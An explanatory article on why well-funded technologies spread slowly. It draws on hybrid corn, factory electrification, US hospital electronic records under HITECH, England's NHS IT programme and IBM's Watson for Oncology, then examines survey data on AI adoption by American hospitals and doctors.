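# Why heavily funded technologies spread slowly, and what that implies for AI deployment timelines

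## What does it mean for a technology to spread, and how is the delay measured?

The diffusion of a technology is its spread among the people or organisations that could use it. This usually takes years and sometimes decades, even for products that work well and that governments or investors have funded heavily. Economists and sociologists have studied the delay since the mid-twentieth century, at first mostly in farming. People now use their methods to debate how soon artificial intelligence (AI) will change medicine, work and the wider economy.

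Hybrid corn is the classic case. *Hybrid Corn*, the economist Zvi Griliches's 1957 doctoral thesis, traces the practical method to 1918, when Donald Jones of the Connecticut Agricultural Experiment Station proposed the "double cross", a way of breeding high-yielding seed without the cost and odd kernel sizes that had made earlier attempts fail. A little hybrid seed went on sale in Connecticut in 1920. Iowa farmers planted hybrids on only 6% of their corn acreage in 1935, seventeen years after Jones's proposal, but on 90% by 1940. Alabama farmers did not reach a tenth of their eventual level until about 1948.

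That history includes several different delays. Invention came first, and availability, when people can buy or use a working version outside a laboratory, came well after it. Adoption is when a person or organisation starts to use the technology, and intensity of use is how much of their relevant work they then do with it. The effect on results, such as higher yields or fewer deaths, comes last. It can lag further still because measured productivity may stall while users pay for training and reorganisation, a pattern economists call a productivity J-curve.

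Whether hybrid corn spread fast or slowly depends on which period one measures. Iowa took about 18 years from 1918 to plant 10% of its corn acreage with hybrids, then four or five more to reach 90%. The measured pace also depends on what one counts. Griliches (1960) pointed out in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* that almost no farmer planted all his corn with hybrids the first time he tried them, so the share of farmers who had tried the seed ran well ahead of the share of acres planted with it. Similarly, the 40% figure for US employees who reported using AI at work, cited by Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, counts adopters regardless of how much of their work they do with it.

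### The S-shaped curve

Plotted against time, the share of users usually traces a stretched S. A few people start, then many follow in quick succession, and the last arrive slowly. Griliches summarised the corn data with the logistic function, which in current notation is

s(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

Here s(t) is the share using the technology at time t, and K is the ceiling where that share levels off. The midpoint t0 is the date at which the share reaches half of K. The rate r, in units per year, sets the speed, and e is the constant 2.718. At any moment the share grows by r × s × (1 − s/K) a year, so growth depends on both how many people already use the technology and how far the share is from its ceiling. Growth is slow near the start and end, and fastest at the midpoint.

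The usual measure of speed is the time from 10% to 90% of the ceiling. Setting s = 0.1K makes the denominator equal to 10, so e^(−r(t − t0)) = 9 and t = t0 − ln(9)/r. Setting s = 0.9K makes the same exponential term equal to 1/9, so t = t0 + ln(9)/r. Subtracting the first date from the second gives 2 ln(9)/r, or about 4.39/r. The climb therefore takes about 15 years if r is 0.3 a year and about 4.4 years if r is 1 a year.

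That result does not depend on K or t0. A technology can therefore spread quickly after a very late start or to a low ceiling, and its speed alone does not indicate either.

Griliches fitted the curve separately to 31 American states and 132 smaller crop-reporting districts. He estimated each ceiling by eye, adjusting K until the points fell on a straight line on special graph paper, and dropped observations below 5% and above 95% of the ceiling. This gave him three numbers for each place: an "origin" (the date at 10% of the ceiling), a slope (r) and a ceiling. Four of the states show how independently these can vary. The last column uses his slopes to calculate the time from 10% to 90% of the ceiling, which is ln(81)/r.

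| State | Reached 10% of ceiling | r per year | Ceiling K | Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 100% | 4.3 |
| Kansas | 1940 | 0.45 | 94% | 9.8 |
| North Carolina | 1945 | 0.35 | 80% | 12.6 |
| Alabama | 1948 | 0.51 | 80% | 8.6 |

Profit explained much of the variation in all three numbers. Griliches described hybrid corn as a method of inventing, because breeders had to develop suitable strains for each locality. Seed companies went first to places where farmers grew the most corn per square mile and where the cost of selling seed was low. Griliches refused to blame southern farmers for starting late, because good hybrids for their land barely existed before the mid-1940s. Once seed was on sale, farmers switched faster where they stood to gain more. Hybrids yielded roughly 15 to 20% more than the old varieties everywhere, so the gain was worth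 more where harvests were larger. Profit also affected the ceilings. In the dry western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, hybrids were profitable only on the better or irrigated land, and use levelled off at around 30 to 60% of the acreage.

Griliches concluded that the spread of an invention can be analyzed economically, like any other investment. He also predicted that wherever people seemed to pass up a profitable innovation, a closer look would show that it had been less profitable than it appeared. This is a useful starting assumption, since slow uptake often reflects the product's shortcomings, but it is hard to refute as a theory because one can nearly always find some hidden cost after the fact. *Hybrid Corn Revisited* (Dixon, 1980) re-examined how much profitability explains differences in the speed of adoption between states, using more recent data and better estimation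 techniques.

The curve's limitations matter more for forecasting than for history. Griliches treated it as a summary device and later acknowledged that time in it was "essentially exogenous", meaning that the share rises as years pass, whatever the underlying causes. He also had data on nearly the whole climb. Early in a climb, when s is far below K, the formula is almost indistinguishable from exponential growth, and quite different ceilings fit the same points. Anyone who fits an S-curve to a technology's first few years is therefore mostly assuming the ceiling.

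### What makes an innovation easy to take up

Griliches asked why adoption differed between places, whereas sociologists had mostly asked why it differed between people. Their best-known answer comes from Everett Rogers's book *Diffusion of Innovations*. According to Newcastle University's TheoryHub guide to the theory, Rogers thought five attributes of an innovation mattered, all as the prospective adopter perceives them. Four speed adoption. Relative advantage is whether the innovation seems better than what it replaces, and compatibility is how well it fits the adopter's values, experience and needs. Trialability is the chance to experiment on a small scale, and observability is how easily other people can see the outcome. The fifth attribute, complexity, is how hard the innovation seems to understand and use, and it slows adoption.

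Hybrid corn did well on nearly all of these criteria. Double-cross seed worked with ordinary planting machinery, a doubtful farmer could test it on a few acres, and neighbours could see the results. The criteria are a good checklist for assessing a technology in this way, but they don't indicate when it will spread or how much each criterion matters. A perceived advantage is also easiest to identify after people have bought the product.

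Griliches found that some of the sociologists' variables, such as indexes of the level of living, did not explain why some states adopted hybrid corn faster than others. He thought they could still help explain which farmers adopted it first. He also conceded that the sociological and economic explanations are hard to separate, because poor farmers and poor corn land tended to be found in the same places.

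Rogers also defined adoption differently, as "full use of an innovation as the best course of action available", according to EBSCO's overview of the fifth edition. An Iowa farmer with one trial field of hybrid corn had not adopted it by that definition, but had adopted it, at low intensity, by the narrower one used here. Studies that seem to disagree about speed sometimes differ only in how they define adoption.

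### Lags between countries

The broadest measurements compare countries. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) tracked 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries, from steamships and railways to personal computers, the internet and MRI scanners. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. Differences in that delay accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

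"Adoption lag" usually means the time from a technology's availability to its adoption by a stated share of possible users. Comin and Hobijn use the term for the time from a technology's invention to when it enters use in a country, so "arrival lag" is a clearer name for what they measure. They inferred the arrival dates from a model in which the use of a technology rises steeply soon after it arrives and then flattens, so a country where use is still rising steeply must have started recently. In the 2008 draft of their paper, they apply this method to merchant shipping and estimate that steam and motor ships arrived in the United States in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959.

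The method fails fairly often. For 394 of the 1,278 pairs of country and technology in the draft, it dated adoption to more than ten years before the technology was invented, and Comin and Hobijn kept only 836 estimates. The average delay among these was 47 years and the median was 35, because some very long delays pull the average up. Many of those delays come from poor countries and nineteenth-century technologies, so 45 years is a poor estimate of how long hospitals in a rich country will take to adopt a new technology.

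Their other main finding is that newer technologies arrive sooner after invention. In the draft, a technology invented ten years later had, on average, a lag 4.3 years shorter, and the slope was almost the same before and after 1950. Part of this trend must be an artefact. A technology from 1983 cannot show a 40-year lag in data that stop in 2003, and countries that had not yet started using a technology are missing from its average. Older technologies are much less affected by this cut-off and show the same trend, so the acceleration looks real even if the latest figures exaggerate it.

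S-curves are little help in describing how a technology's use grows after it arrives. The number of possible adopters has a natural limit, but electricity use per person or the number of telephones can keep rising for a century. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, which covers about 115 technologies, reports that they do not follow a logistic path when the measure includes how intensively they are used. *An Intensive Exploration of Technology Diffusion* found that countries differ more in how intensively they use technologies than in when they adopt them, and that intensity of use accounts for about 40% of the variation in income.

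For most of the past two centuries, the gap between rich and poor countries in how intensively they use technologies widened, even as the gap in when those technologies arrive narrowed. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) estimated both arrival lags and intensity of use for 25 technologies in 139 countries. It found that non-Western countries used the average technology at 47% of the Western level. In the paper's growth model, the two trends reproduce about three-quarters of the widening in the income gap between Western and other countries since 1820.

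Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the analysis to 31 technologies in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, using newer data from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. They found an average arrival lag of 41 years, and that developing economies used the technologies 53% as intensively as advanced ones. The gap in intensity had closed for mobile networks, where developing economies stood at 98% of the advanced-economy level for 3G and 135% for 4G. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* presents this as a historical reversal.

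The evidence for a reversal is more limited than that, because it comes from three generations of one technology, all measured by the number of people a network covers. Someone within range of a 4G mast may not own a phone, so coverage is closer to a measure of availability than of intensity of use. In the same estimates, developing economies are at about 44% of the advanced level for the internet itself.

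The same table shows how much the starting date matters. Electric cars have an average arrival lag of 37 years because the lag is counted from a General Motors prototype in 1973, and solar power has a lag of 56 years because it is counted from a Bell Labs cell in 1954. For much of that time, there was little an ordinary buyer would have wanted. The lag was 14 years for kidney transplants and 6 for the internet.

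### What funding pays for

"Heavily funded" can mean at least three things, and each affects a different stage of a technology's spread. Research money mostly helps a technology get invented and become available sooner. In the 1920s the US Department of Agriculture used federal funds to coordinate corn breeding across the experiment stations. Minnesota and Wisconsin, whose stations started early, had hybrids sooner than expected from the size of their corn crop, while most southeastern stations produced little of importance until the mid-1940s.

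Private capital pays for turning a result into a product and then for selling it. In one Iowa district, the number of hybrid seed producers entering the yield trials rose from 5 in 1935 to 50 in 1941. Companies sold almost 90% of Corn Belt seed through salesmen who visited each farmer. Farms in the South were too small to justify the expense of these visits, so farmers there had to buy seed at a store.

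Purchase subsidies, such as payments to hospitals that install electronic health records (the software that holds patients' files), lower the price of adoption. They do little for intensity of use unless the payment depends on it, because a buyer can take the money and leave the equipment unused. We should therefore expect a billion dollars of venture capital and a billion dollars of subsidy to have different effects. A technology with plenty of research money and few users may never have become a product worth buying.

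### Which cases get studied

Evidence on slow diffusion has a selection problem. Writers favor technologies that spread surprisingly slowly, because one that took 40 years to change factories makes a better story than one that everybody bought within five. A forecast based on such cases will overestimate the delay.

The large datasets are biased in a different way. Fink and colleagues, like Comin and Mestieri before them, included only major technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted. A technology that never spread has no arrival lag, so it cannot lengthen the average. The 41-year figure is therefore an average over technologies that succeeded, and a product that is still spreading may not become one of them. Neither kind of evidence gives the odds that a new technology will spread. Estimating those odds would require choosing cases by a rule fixed in advance, such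 as every medical device that a regulator approved in a given year, and counting the abandoned ones too.

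## Why does money alone not make a technology spread quickly?

Three things commonly hold back a well-funded technology. First, the product may not be good enough, so more funding only buys more copies of something people have good reason not to use. Second, the product may work only if its users also pay for training, new procedures or new buildings, which economists call complementary investment, and the funding may not cover these. Third, the benefits may go to someone other than the buyer, so a technology that is worth its cost to society as a whole can be a poor purchase for the organisation paying for it.

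All of these cases fit Griliches's rule that a neglected innovation is usually less profitable than it looks, but they need different remedies. A subsidy works well when the buyer pays for benefits that go to other people. It helps less when a hospital can't find anyone to redesign its procedures. If the product is bad, a subsidy can make matters worse, because people buy it anyway and its faults take longer to emerge. All three problems look the same from the outside, as an expensive system with few users, and a single project can have all three at once.

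### Electric motors in steam-age factories

The electric motor is the standard example of complementary investment. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machinery a year later. Yet motors made up less than 5% of American factories' capacity for driving machines in 1899, according to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983). The share rose to 25% in 1909, just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. Productivity growth picked up even later. For about three decades, manufacturing output grew by less than 1% a year relative to the capital and labour used, according to *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003). From 1919 to 1929 this rate was above 5%.

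The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Economists at the time could not understand why computers had done so little for measured productivity, and David answered that electricity had once looked just as disappointing. He based his argument on how factories used power.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts linked these to shorter shafts and then to the machines, which therefore had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts and belts ran all day, even when few machines were in use. Turning the shafts alone took about a third to three-quarters of the engine's power. If a main shaft broke, work stopped throughout the room and sometimes throughout the factory.

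The first owners to electrify replaced the engine with a motor and kept everything else. At the Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through belts and pulleys. The mill gained access to power from a dam upriver, but work on the mill floor went on as before. Large factories without cheap water power nearby had little reason to switch, because big steam engines were fairly efficient and the young electric utilities charged a lot for current or could not supply enough of it.

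In the 1890s engineers began to split the shafting into shorter lengths, each with its own motor and group of machines. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors to turn a total of about a mile of shafting. A department could now shut down its shafts when it had no work, and a typical factory burned 20 to 25% less coal. But Devine put fuel at only 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so even a 25% saving lowered total cost by less than 1%.

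The large gain came from unit drive, in which every machine has its own motor. This needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its machine's heaviest load, and it usually cost somewhat more to install. But without shafts, managers could place machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead and build lighter, single-storey factories in which materials moved in one direction. In 1901 F. B. Crocker of Columbia University summarised manufacturers' reports of output gains that often reached 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. The typical gain was probably smaller, because these firms were pleased enough with their results to describe them to engineering societies. But even a quarter of the reported gain would have been worth far more than the coal saved.

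Engineers understood much of this by 1904, but adoption still took another twenty years. David attributed the delay to old factories that still worked. Suppose an old steam factory costs $90,000 a year to run, while a new electric one would cost $75,000 a year to run plus $25,000 a year for the building and equipment. A firm starting from nothing would choose electricity, since it would have to pay for a building either way. The owner of the steam factory has already paid for his, so he compares $90,000 with $100,000 and reasonably keeps the old factory until it wears out.

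Expertise was scarce as well. Each kind of factory needed its own layout, and industry first had to build up "a cadre of experienced factory architects and electrical engineers" (David, quoted in Pethokoukis, 2023, *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*). Electricity prices also fell substantially in real terms only after 1914 to 1917, once large regional utilities had displaced factories' own generators.

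Electrification explains only part of the 1920s boom. David and Wright give equal weight to the labour market. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, hourly industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher relative to prices than a decade earlier, and firms hired more selectively and kept workers longer. Good investment conditions also gave owners a reason to build new plants. The forty-year delay therefore partly reflects the circumstances of one country at one time, and is not the natural delay for every important technology. Even so, a government that subsidised electric motors in 1895 would mostly have got more motors turning the old shafts.

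### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation also distorts the statistics by which people judge whether a technology is paying off. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, started from the usual way of measuring productivity growth:

g(Y) = s(K) × g(K) + s(N) × g(N) + g(A)

Here g is a growth rate, Y is output, K is capital, N is labour, and s(K) and s(N) are the shares of output that go to capital and labour. Statisticians measure everything except g(A), and treat what is left over as productivity growth. The calculation is only as good as their list of inputs and outputs, which mostly leaves out things like staff training and better procedures. These are an output in the year a firm creates them and an input in every later year it uses them.

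A hypothetical firm has 100 workers, each of whom makes one unit of goods a year. When it adopts a new technology, ten of them stop making goods for two years to redesign how the firm operates. In the third year, all 100 workers make goods again, and the firm produces 108 units.

| Year | Workers making goods | Workers redesigning | Goods produced | Measured productivity | Corrected productivity |
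|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 108 | 1.08 | 1.04 |

In years 1 and 2 the accounts show the same wage bill and fewer goods, so measured productivity falls by 10%. The firm has also made 20 units' worth of new procedures, and counting those brings productivity back to 1.00. The error is reversed in year 3. If the new procedures are an asset that contributes 4 units a year, only 104 of the 108 units reflect the productivity of the workers and the technology, but measured productivity includes all 108. It rises by 20% between years 2 and 3, although the true improvement is 4%. Over time, measured productivity dips and then climbs above its starting point, roughly like a J. The error disappears in the long run, once the firm's investment and its stock of procedures settle at a steady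 level.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used share prices to estimate how large these hidden assets are. If investors value a firm at more than the assets on its books, and the gap is larger at firms with more computers, the method treats the extra as the value of the training and reorganisation that came with the computers. On that basis, they estimated that the level of US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure. The method depends heavily on investors being right, and a high share price can also reflect a monopoly or a bubble.

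The J-curve is mainly a theory of measurement and does not explain why a technology spreads slowly. It does explain why a sensible manager may give up early, since the costs come immediately and look like losses. But a technology that will never pay off produces the same dip, so a buyer cannot tell from early data whether returns will recover. This is a serious weakness when using the J-curve to forecast the effects of AI.

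*The Trillion Dollar Conundrum* (Dranove, Forman and colleagues, 2014) followed thousands of American hospitals from 1996 to 2009 and compared their operating costs before and after they adopted electronic records. Costs rose at first. Hospitals in places with many computer specialists and computer-using firms had lower costs after three years, while those elsewhere still had higher costs after six, although the software was broadly similar. This suggests that local skills decided whether the investment paid off, but it is not proof, because hospitals that choose to computerise may differ in other ways from those that do not.

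### HITECH and American hospitals

Electronic health records are also a clear case of one party paying for another's benefit. A hospital buys the software, trains the staff and puts up with the disruption, but much of the gain, such as fewer repeated tests and safer prescribing, goes to patients, insurers and whichever doctor sees the patient next. More than 70% of hospitals without such a system also said in a survey that they lacked the capital for one, according to BenefitsPRO (2009), which cited the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health charity.

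Congress responded in February 2009 with the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act, part of that year's economic stimulus. It offered payments to hospitals and doctors who installed certified software and then met standards called Meaningful Use. The first stage dealt mostly with recording information and set 15 core objectives for clinicians, and later stages required more. From 2015, the government cut payments from Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, to those who had not taken part. Everson, Rubin and Friedman (2020), in *Reconsidering hospital EHR adoption at the dawn of HITECH*, put total incentive payments at $21.8 billion for hospitals and $16.2 billion for office-based practitioners. About 98% of eligible hospitals took part, compared with 60% of eligible practitioners.

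Adoption then rose quickly. The figures below come from *Non-federal Acute Care Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption* (2026) by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the federal agency that ran the certification scheme.

| Year | Hospitals with a "basic" EHR | Hospitals with a certified EHR |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 9% | – |
| 2010 | 16% | – |
| 2012 | 44% | 91% |
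| 2014 | 76% | 99% |
| 2016 | 88% | 99% |
| 2018 | 98% | 99% |
| 2024 | – | 99% |

On the "basic" measure, hospitals took about eight years to go from 10% to 90% adoption, roughly twice as long as Iowa's corn farmers but less time than North Carolina's. The two columns differ because a "basic" system had to perform ten specified functions in at least one clinical unit, whereas a hospital could own certified software without yet using all of it. By 2024 the figures had stopped changing, and ONC has said that it will not formally report hospital adoption again.

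Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha (2017) estimated how much HITECH payments sped up hospitals' adoption of electronic records by comparing eligible hospitals with kinds that Congress had left out, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals. They followed 4,268 eligible and 851 ineligible hospitals from 2008 to 2015, according to Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption*. Adoption among eligible hospitals rose by 3.2 percentage points a year before the payments and 14.2 afterwards. Among ineligible hospitals, the yearly rise went from 0.1 to 3.3 points, according to the University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017). The yearly rise therefore grew by about 8 points more among eligible hospitals, a difference one can credit to HITECH.

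That subtraction assumes that both groups would have sped up equally without the payments, which is doubtful because eligible hospitals were already ahead and adopting faster. Adoption along an S-curve speeds up by itself until the midpoint, so some of those 8 points would probably have come anyway.

*Investment Subsidies and the Adoption of Electronic Medical Records in Hospitals* (Dranove, Garthwaite and colleagues, 2014) gives a much less favorable estimate of HITECH's effect. It studied independent hospitals and used a looser definition of adoption. The share with electronic records rose from 48% in 2008 to 77% in 2011, and the paper estimated that it would have reached 67% without HITECH. It also estimated that the share would have reached 77% by 2013 with no federal money. Because the government paid every qualifying hospital, including the many that would have bought the software anyway,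 each additional adoption cost $48 million.

The 9% starting point also makes the programme look more effective than it was, because a hospital with nine of the ten functions counted as having no system. Everson and colleagues reanalysed the 2008 survey and found that the median hospital already had six of the functions and that the most common number was eight. About 73% of hospitals said they had at least partly installed a system. Patients' demographic details were on computer at 84% of hospitals but doctors' notes at only 27%, so hospitals had started with the parts that required the least from their doctors.

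HITECH clearly sped up adoption, but there is disagreement over whether it did so by two years or rather more. The case for more is strongest for the hospitals that adopted last, because Dranove's estimate stops in 2011, before the penalties began and before most of the reluctant hospitals had adopted. A subsidy that runs for a few years and then turns into a penalty is a fairly good way to get organisations to buy something that already exists and that they half intended to buy. This is consistent with the fifty years of research that followed Griliches.

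### What the payments did not buy

Congress wanted records that would follow patients from one doctor to another, but this was much harder to achieve. Hospitals had to show that they had certain functions and used them for certain tasks, and critics quoted in *The digital divide among U.S. Hospitals delivering health services to populations* described the result as "check the box" compliance. In 2024, 99% of hospitals let patients view their records online, but only 56% let them bring in records from other organisations, according to federal data reported in Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals made EHR engagement gains but key gaps remain*.

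The most likely reason that record sharing has lagged is again that a hospital pays to make its own records easy to move, while the benefit goes to the next hospital, which may be a competitor. Weak links between software from different companies also contribute. The gap between adopting electronic records and sharing them is wide at mental health and addiction clinics, to which HITECH offered little. About 68% of them now keep records only electronically, but only 19% belong to an exchange through which providers share records, according to Hooper Lundy's *ONC Data Brief on EHR Adoption*. In the same survey, two-thirds of these facilities said they were unfamiliar with such exchanges or did not know of one in their area, as TechTarget noted.

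Doctors meanwhile took on a lot of typing. In a 2016 study by Christine Sinsky and colleagues, observers followed 57 American physicians, who spent 27% of their working day face to face with patients and 49% on the record system and other desk work. The study cannot show how much software changed this, because there was no comparable measurement from the years of paper records, which also took time. It does show that doctors enter the data. Billing departments, insurers and regulators get much of the use out of it.

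Savings from electronic health records are hard to find. Some analysts once suggested that the records could cut American health spending by a third or more, according to NBER's *Does Health Information Technology Reduce Costs?* Research reviewed in *Association of Electronic Health Record Use Above Meaningful Use Thresholds* found that hospitals that reached the Meaningful Use standard did not go on to spend less per patient or earn better margins. The evidence for safer care is stronger, but most of it compares hospitals with full systems to hospitals with almost none, and these hospitals differ in many other ways. Safety also depends on how each hospital sets up its system. The government tested products before installation, but its checks on how they worked afterwards "were never effective", according to *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*.

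In comments reported by Medical Xpress (2017), Adler-Milstein accepted that HITECH might not feel like money well spent, but expected that it would a decade later, as people kept improving the systems. That is a J-curve forecast for 2027. The recent spread of AI tools that work through electronic records may support it, since a hospital with paper records could not use most of them.

### The English National Programme for IT

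In 2002, seven years before HITECH, the government in England launched the National Programme for IT, which was to give every patient of the National Health Service (NHS) an electronic record that any hospital or family doctor could open. Under HITECH, American hospitals picked their own software and then claimed a payment, whereas in England, officials in London chose the suppliers and signed ten-year contracts on everyone's behalf. They divided the country into five regions, each with one main contractor, and hospitals had little say in which system they would get.

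The main contracts were worth about £6.2 billion. In 2006 the National Audit Office, which checks government spending for Parliament, estimated the full cost at £12.4 billion, including local costs and other items. By then the programme was in trouble. Accenture gave up its two regions that year, and the NHS ended its contract with Fujitsu in 2008 after they failed to agree on changes. In the north and the Midlands, the contractor CSC was to supply Lorenzo, a product still under development when the contracts began.

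In May 2011 the National Audit Office concluded that the £2.7 billion the NHS had spent on detailed care records had not been value for money, and it had no confidence that the remaining £4.3 billion would be better spent. By then the original aim of a record for every patient could no longer be achieved. That September ministers announced that they would dismantle the programme and let hospitals choose their own systems. They said that a single, centrally imposed system did not suit a service made up of such different organisations.

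Final spending came in below the plan, mainly because the government paid suppliers on delivery and they delivered little. In 2013 the National Audit Office reported a forecast total cost of £9.8 billion. Up to March 2012 the programme had cost £7.3 billion and produced estimated benefits of £3.7 billion. Also in 2013, the Public Accounts Committee of the House of Commons examined the CSC contracts, which had been worth £3.1 billion for systems at 220 NHS organisations. After renegotiation only 22 organisations were going to take Lorenzo, and the Department of Health still expected to pay £2.2 billion.

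The programme did succeed in building a national broadband network for the NHS, and it put digital X-ray and scan storage into every acute hospital by the end of 2007, in about three years. Hospitals still waiting for care records had the same central management and the same kind of contracts, so the difference lay in the products. Image storage already existed, did much the same job everywhere and replaced film without changing what radiologists looked for. A care record system affects the work of nearly everyone in a hospital, and each hospital did that work in its own way.

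This case had all the problems described at the start of this section. Lorenzo was unfinished. The contracts paid for software but left hospitals to find much of the time and staff for the changes it required. The people who chose the system were not the people who would use it, so a hospital manager had good reason to wait and see whether the next version was better. The comparison with HITECH does not by itself show that central purchasing fails and subsidies work, because American hospitals started with more of the technology in place and could choose among products that other hospitals were already using.

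### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson became famous in 2011, when it beat two human champions on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. IBM then set out to turn it into a medical tool, and spent about $4 billion buying health data companies. Its best-known medical product was Watson for Oncology, developed with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. A doctor entered a patient's details, and the software returned a ranked list of treatments with supporting literature.

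When the health news service STAT investigated in September 2017, it found that only a few dozen hospitals around the world had bought IBM's Watson for Oncology. STAT also found that Watson's recommendations came largely from the judgement of the Memorial Sloan Kettering specialists who had trained it, not from patterns it had discovered in patient records. The following year STAT obtained internal IBM presentations that described unsafe and incorrect recommendations. According to the presentations, the training had relied on small numbers of invented patients, at most a few hundred for each type of cancer. Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that the unsafe example had come up in testing and that no real patient had received the treatment.

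The published evaluations mostly measured how often Watson agreed with local doctors. At Manipal Hospitals in India, its suggestions for 638 breast cancer patients matched those of the hospital's panel of specialists in 93% of cases. In a South Korean study of 656 colon cancer patients, the figure was 49%. Part of the gap reflects differences in local guidelines and in which drugs insurers cover, so disagreement did not always mean Watson was wrong. Even high agreement would have given hospitals little reason to buy Watson, because doctors learn little from software that agrees with them. They also have no good reason to follow it when it disagrees unless someone has shown that patients do better as a result. IBM never produced a trial showing this.

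A separate Watson-based adviser, commissioned by the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, went wrong for more ordinary reasons. University of Texas auditors reported in late 2016 that it had cost $62 million and had never been used for patients. During the project, MD Anderson switched to a new electronic record system that the adviser did not work with. The auditors focused on how the hospital had bought and paid for the project, and explicitly gave no opinion on the software's quality.

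IBM's Watson health business had money, a well-known brand and publicity, but most hospitals looked at what the product did and declined it, as southern farmers had done with corn seed bred for Iowa. IBM sold most of the business to an investment firm in 2022. The episode is better evidence that hospitals can judge new technology than that they resist it, though people sometimes cite it as evidence of resistance. A forecaster who counts Watson as a case of slow diffusion will overestimate how long hospitals would take to adopt a system that works.

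## How quickly have hospitals and doctors taken up AI?

Hospitals mostly turned down Watson for Oncology, but they have bought newer AI tools quickly. In 2025, 81% of American hospitals reported using some kind of AI, and by early 2026 about 72% of American doctors did too. Much of the recent growth has come from generative AI, especially ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. But these figures count any use, however rare. In studies that track individual visits, many doctors who have a scribe leave it off for most of their patients.

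### Hospitals

The best figures come from the American Hospital Association's yearly survey of US hospitals on information technology. The association sends it to chief executives and asks that whoever knows most about the subject fill it in. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) analysed answers from 2,174 hospitals in 2024. It found that 31.5% used generative AI integrated with their electronic health records, and another 24.7% planned to within a year. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) studied 2,203 hospitals in the 2025 survey. It found that 77% used generative AI and 69% used predictive AI, which estimates a risk or classifies a case.

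The 77% is more than double the 2024 figure of 31.5%, but the 2024 question covered only large language models integrated with the record system. In 2025 the association asked separately about integrated tools and tools outside the record system, and the 77% includes both. Counting only integrated tools, the 2025 figure is 61%, nearly double the 2024 figure, although the 2025 wording was slightly broader because it covered generative AI in general.

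Hospitals adopted generative AI roughly as they had planned. In 2024, 56% were either already using it or planning to start within a year, which is close to the 61%. Richwine and colleagues write that adoption "far exceeded" these projections, but they are comparing the 56% with the 77%.

The figures for predictive AI help show how much the results depend on the questionnaire. The 2024 predictive AI percentages below are sums of the separate categories that Everson and colleagues reported.

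| Hospitals using | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI integrated with the EHR | 31.5% | 61% |
| Any generative AI | not asked | 77% |
| Predictive AI integrated with the EHR | 68.5% | 57% |
| Any predictive AI | 76% | 69% |

The results imply that more than one hospital in ten stopped using predictive AI inside its record system within a year, which is unlikely. The new pair of questions probably led some hospitals to classify the same tools differently, and the researchers also changed their rules for which hospitals counted as users. Such changes seem able to move the results by about ten points, which is too little to explain the rise in generative AI but enough to cast doubt on the claim that it has overtaken predictive AI. The 77% of hospitals using generative AI is almost the same as the 76% that used predictive AI a year earlier.

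If generative AI spreads along a logistic curve until every hospital uses it, a rise from 31.5% to 61% in one year implies a growth rate (r) of about 1.2, so going from 10% to 90% would take about 3.6 years. Iowa's corn farmers took 4.3 years, and hospitals took about eight to adopt basic electronic records. The estimate is rough because it depends on only two data points and an assumption of full adoption. The purchases are also very different, because a hospital can start using generative AI by buying subscriptions for a few doctors.

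Hospitals that used any AI reported an average of 9.4 of the 16 uses on the survey's list. The most common were ambient scribes (73% of all hospitals), predicting inpatients' health risks (70%) and identifying high-risk outpatients (59%). About a third used AI to write discharge summaries or to run a chatbot for patients. AI of either kind was more common at hospitals in multi-hospital systems than at independent ones, and at hospitals with the highest operating margins. The survey contains almost nothing about how heavily hospitals used each tool, because a hospital could report using scribes whether five of its doctors used one or five hundred did.

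### Doctors

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest professional body for US doctors, gave doctors a list of 17 uses of AI and asked which they "currently incorporate" into their practice. In the results, published as the *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) ("augmented intelligence" is the AMA's preferred term for AI), 72% picked at least one use, and another 9% were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The AMA's announcement, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), overstates the rise because it adds these two groups together to report that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices, compared with 38% in 2023. The full report describes the 81% as "awareness or use".

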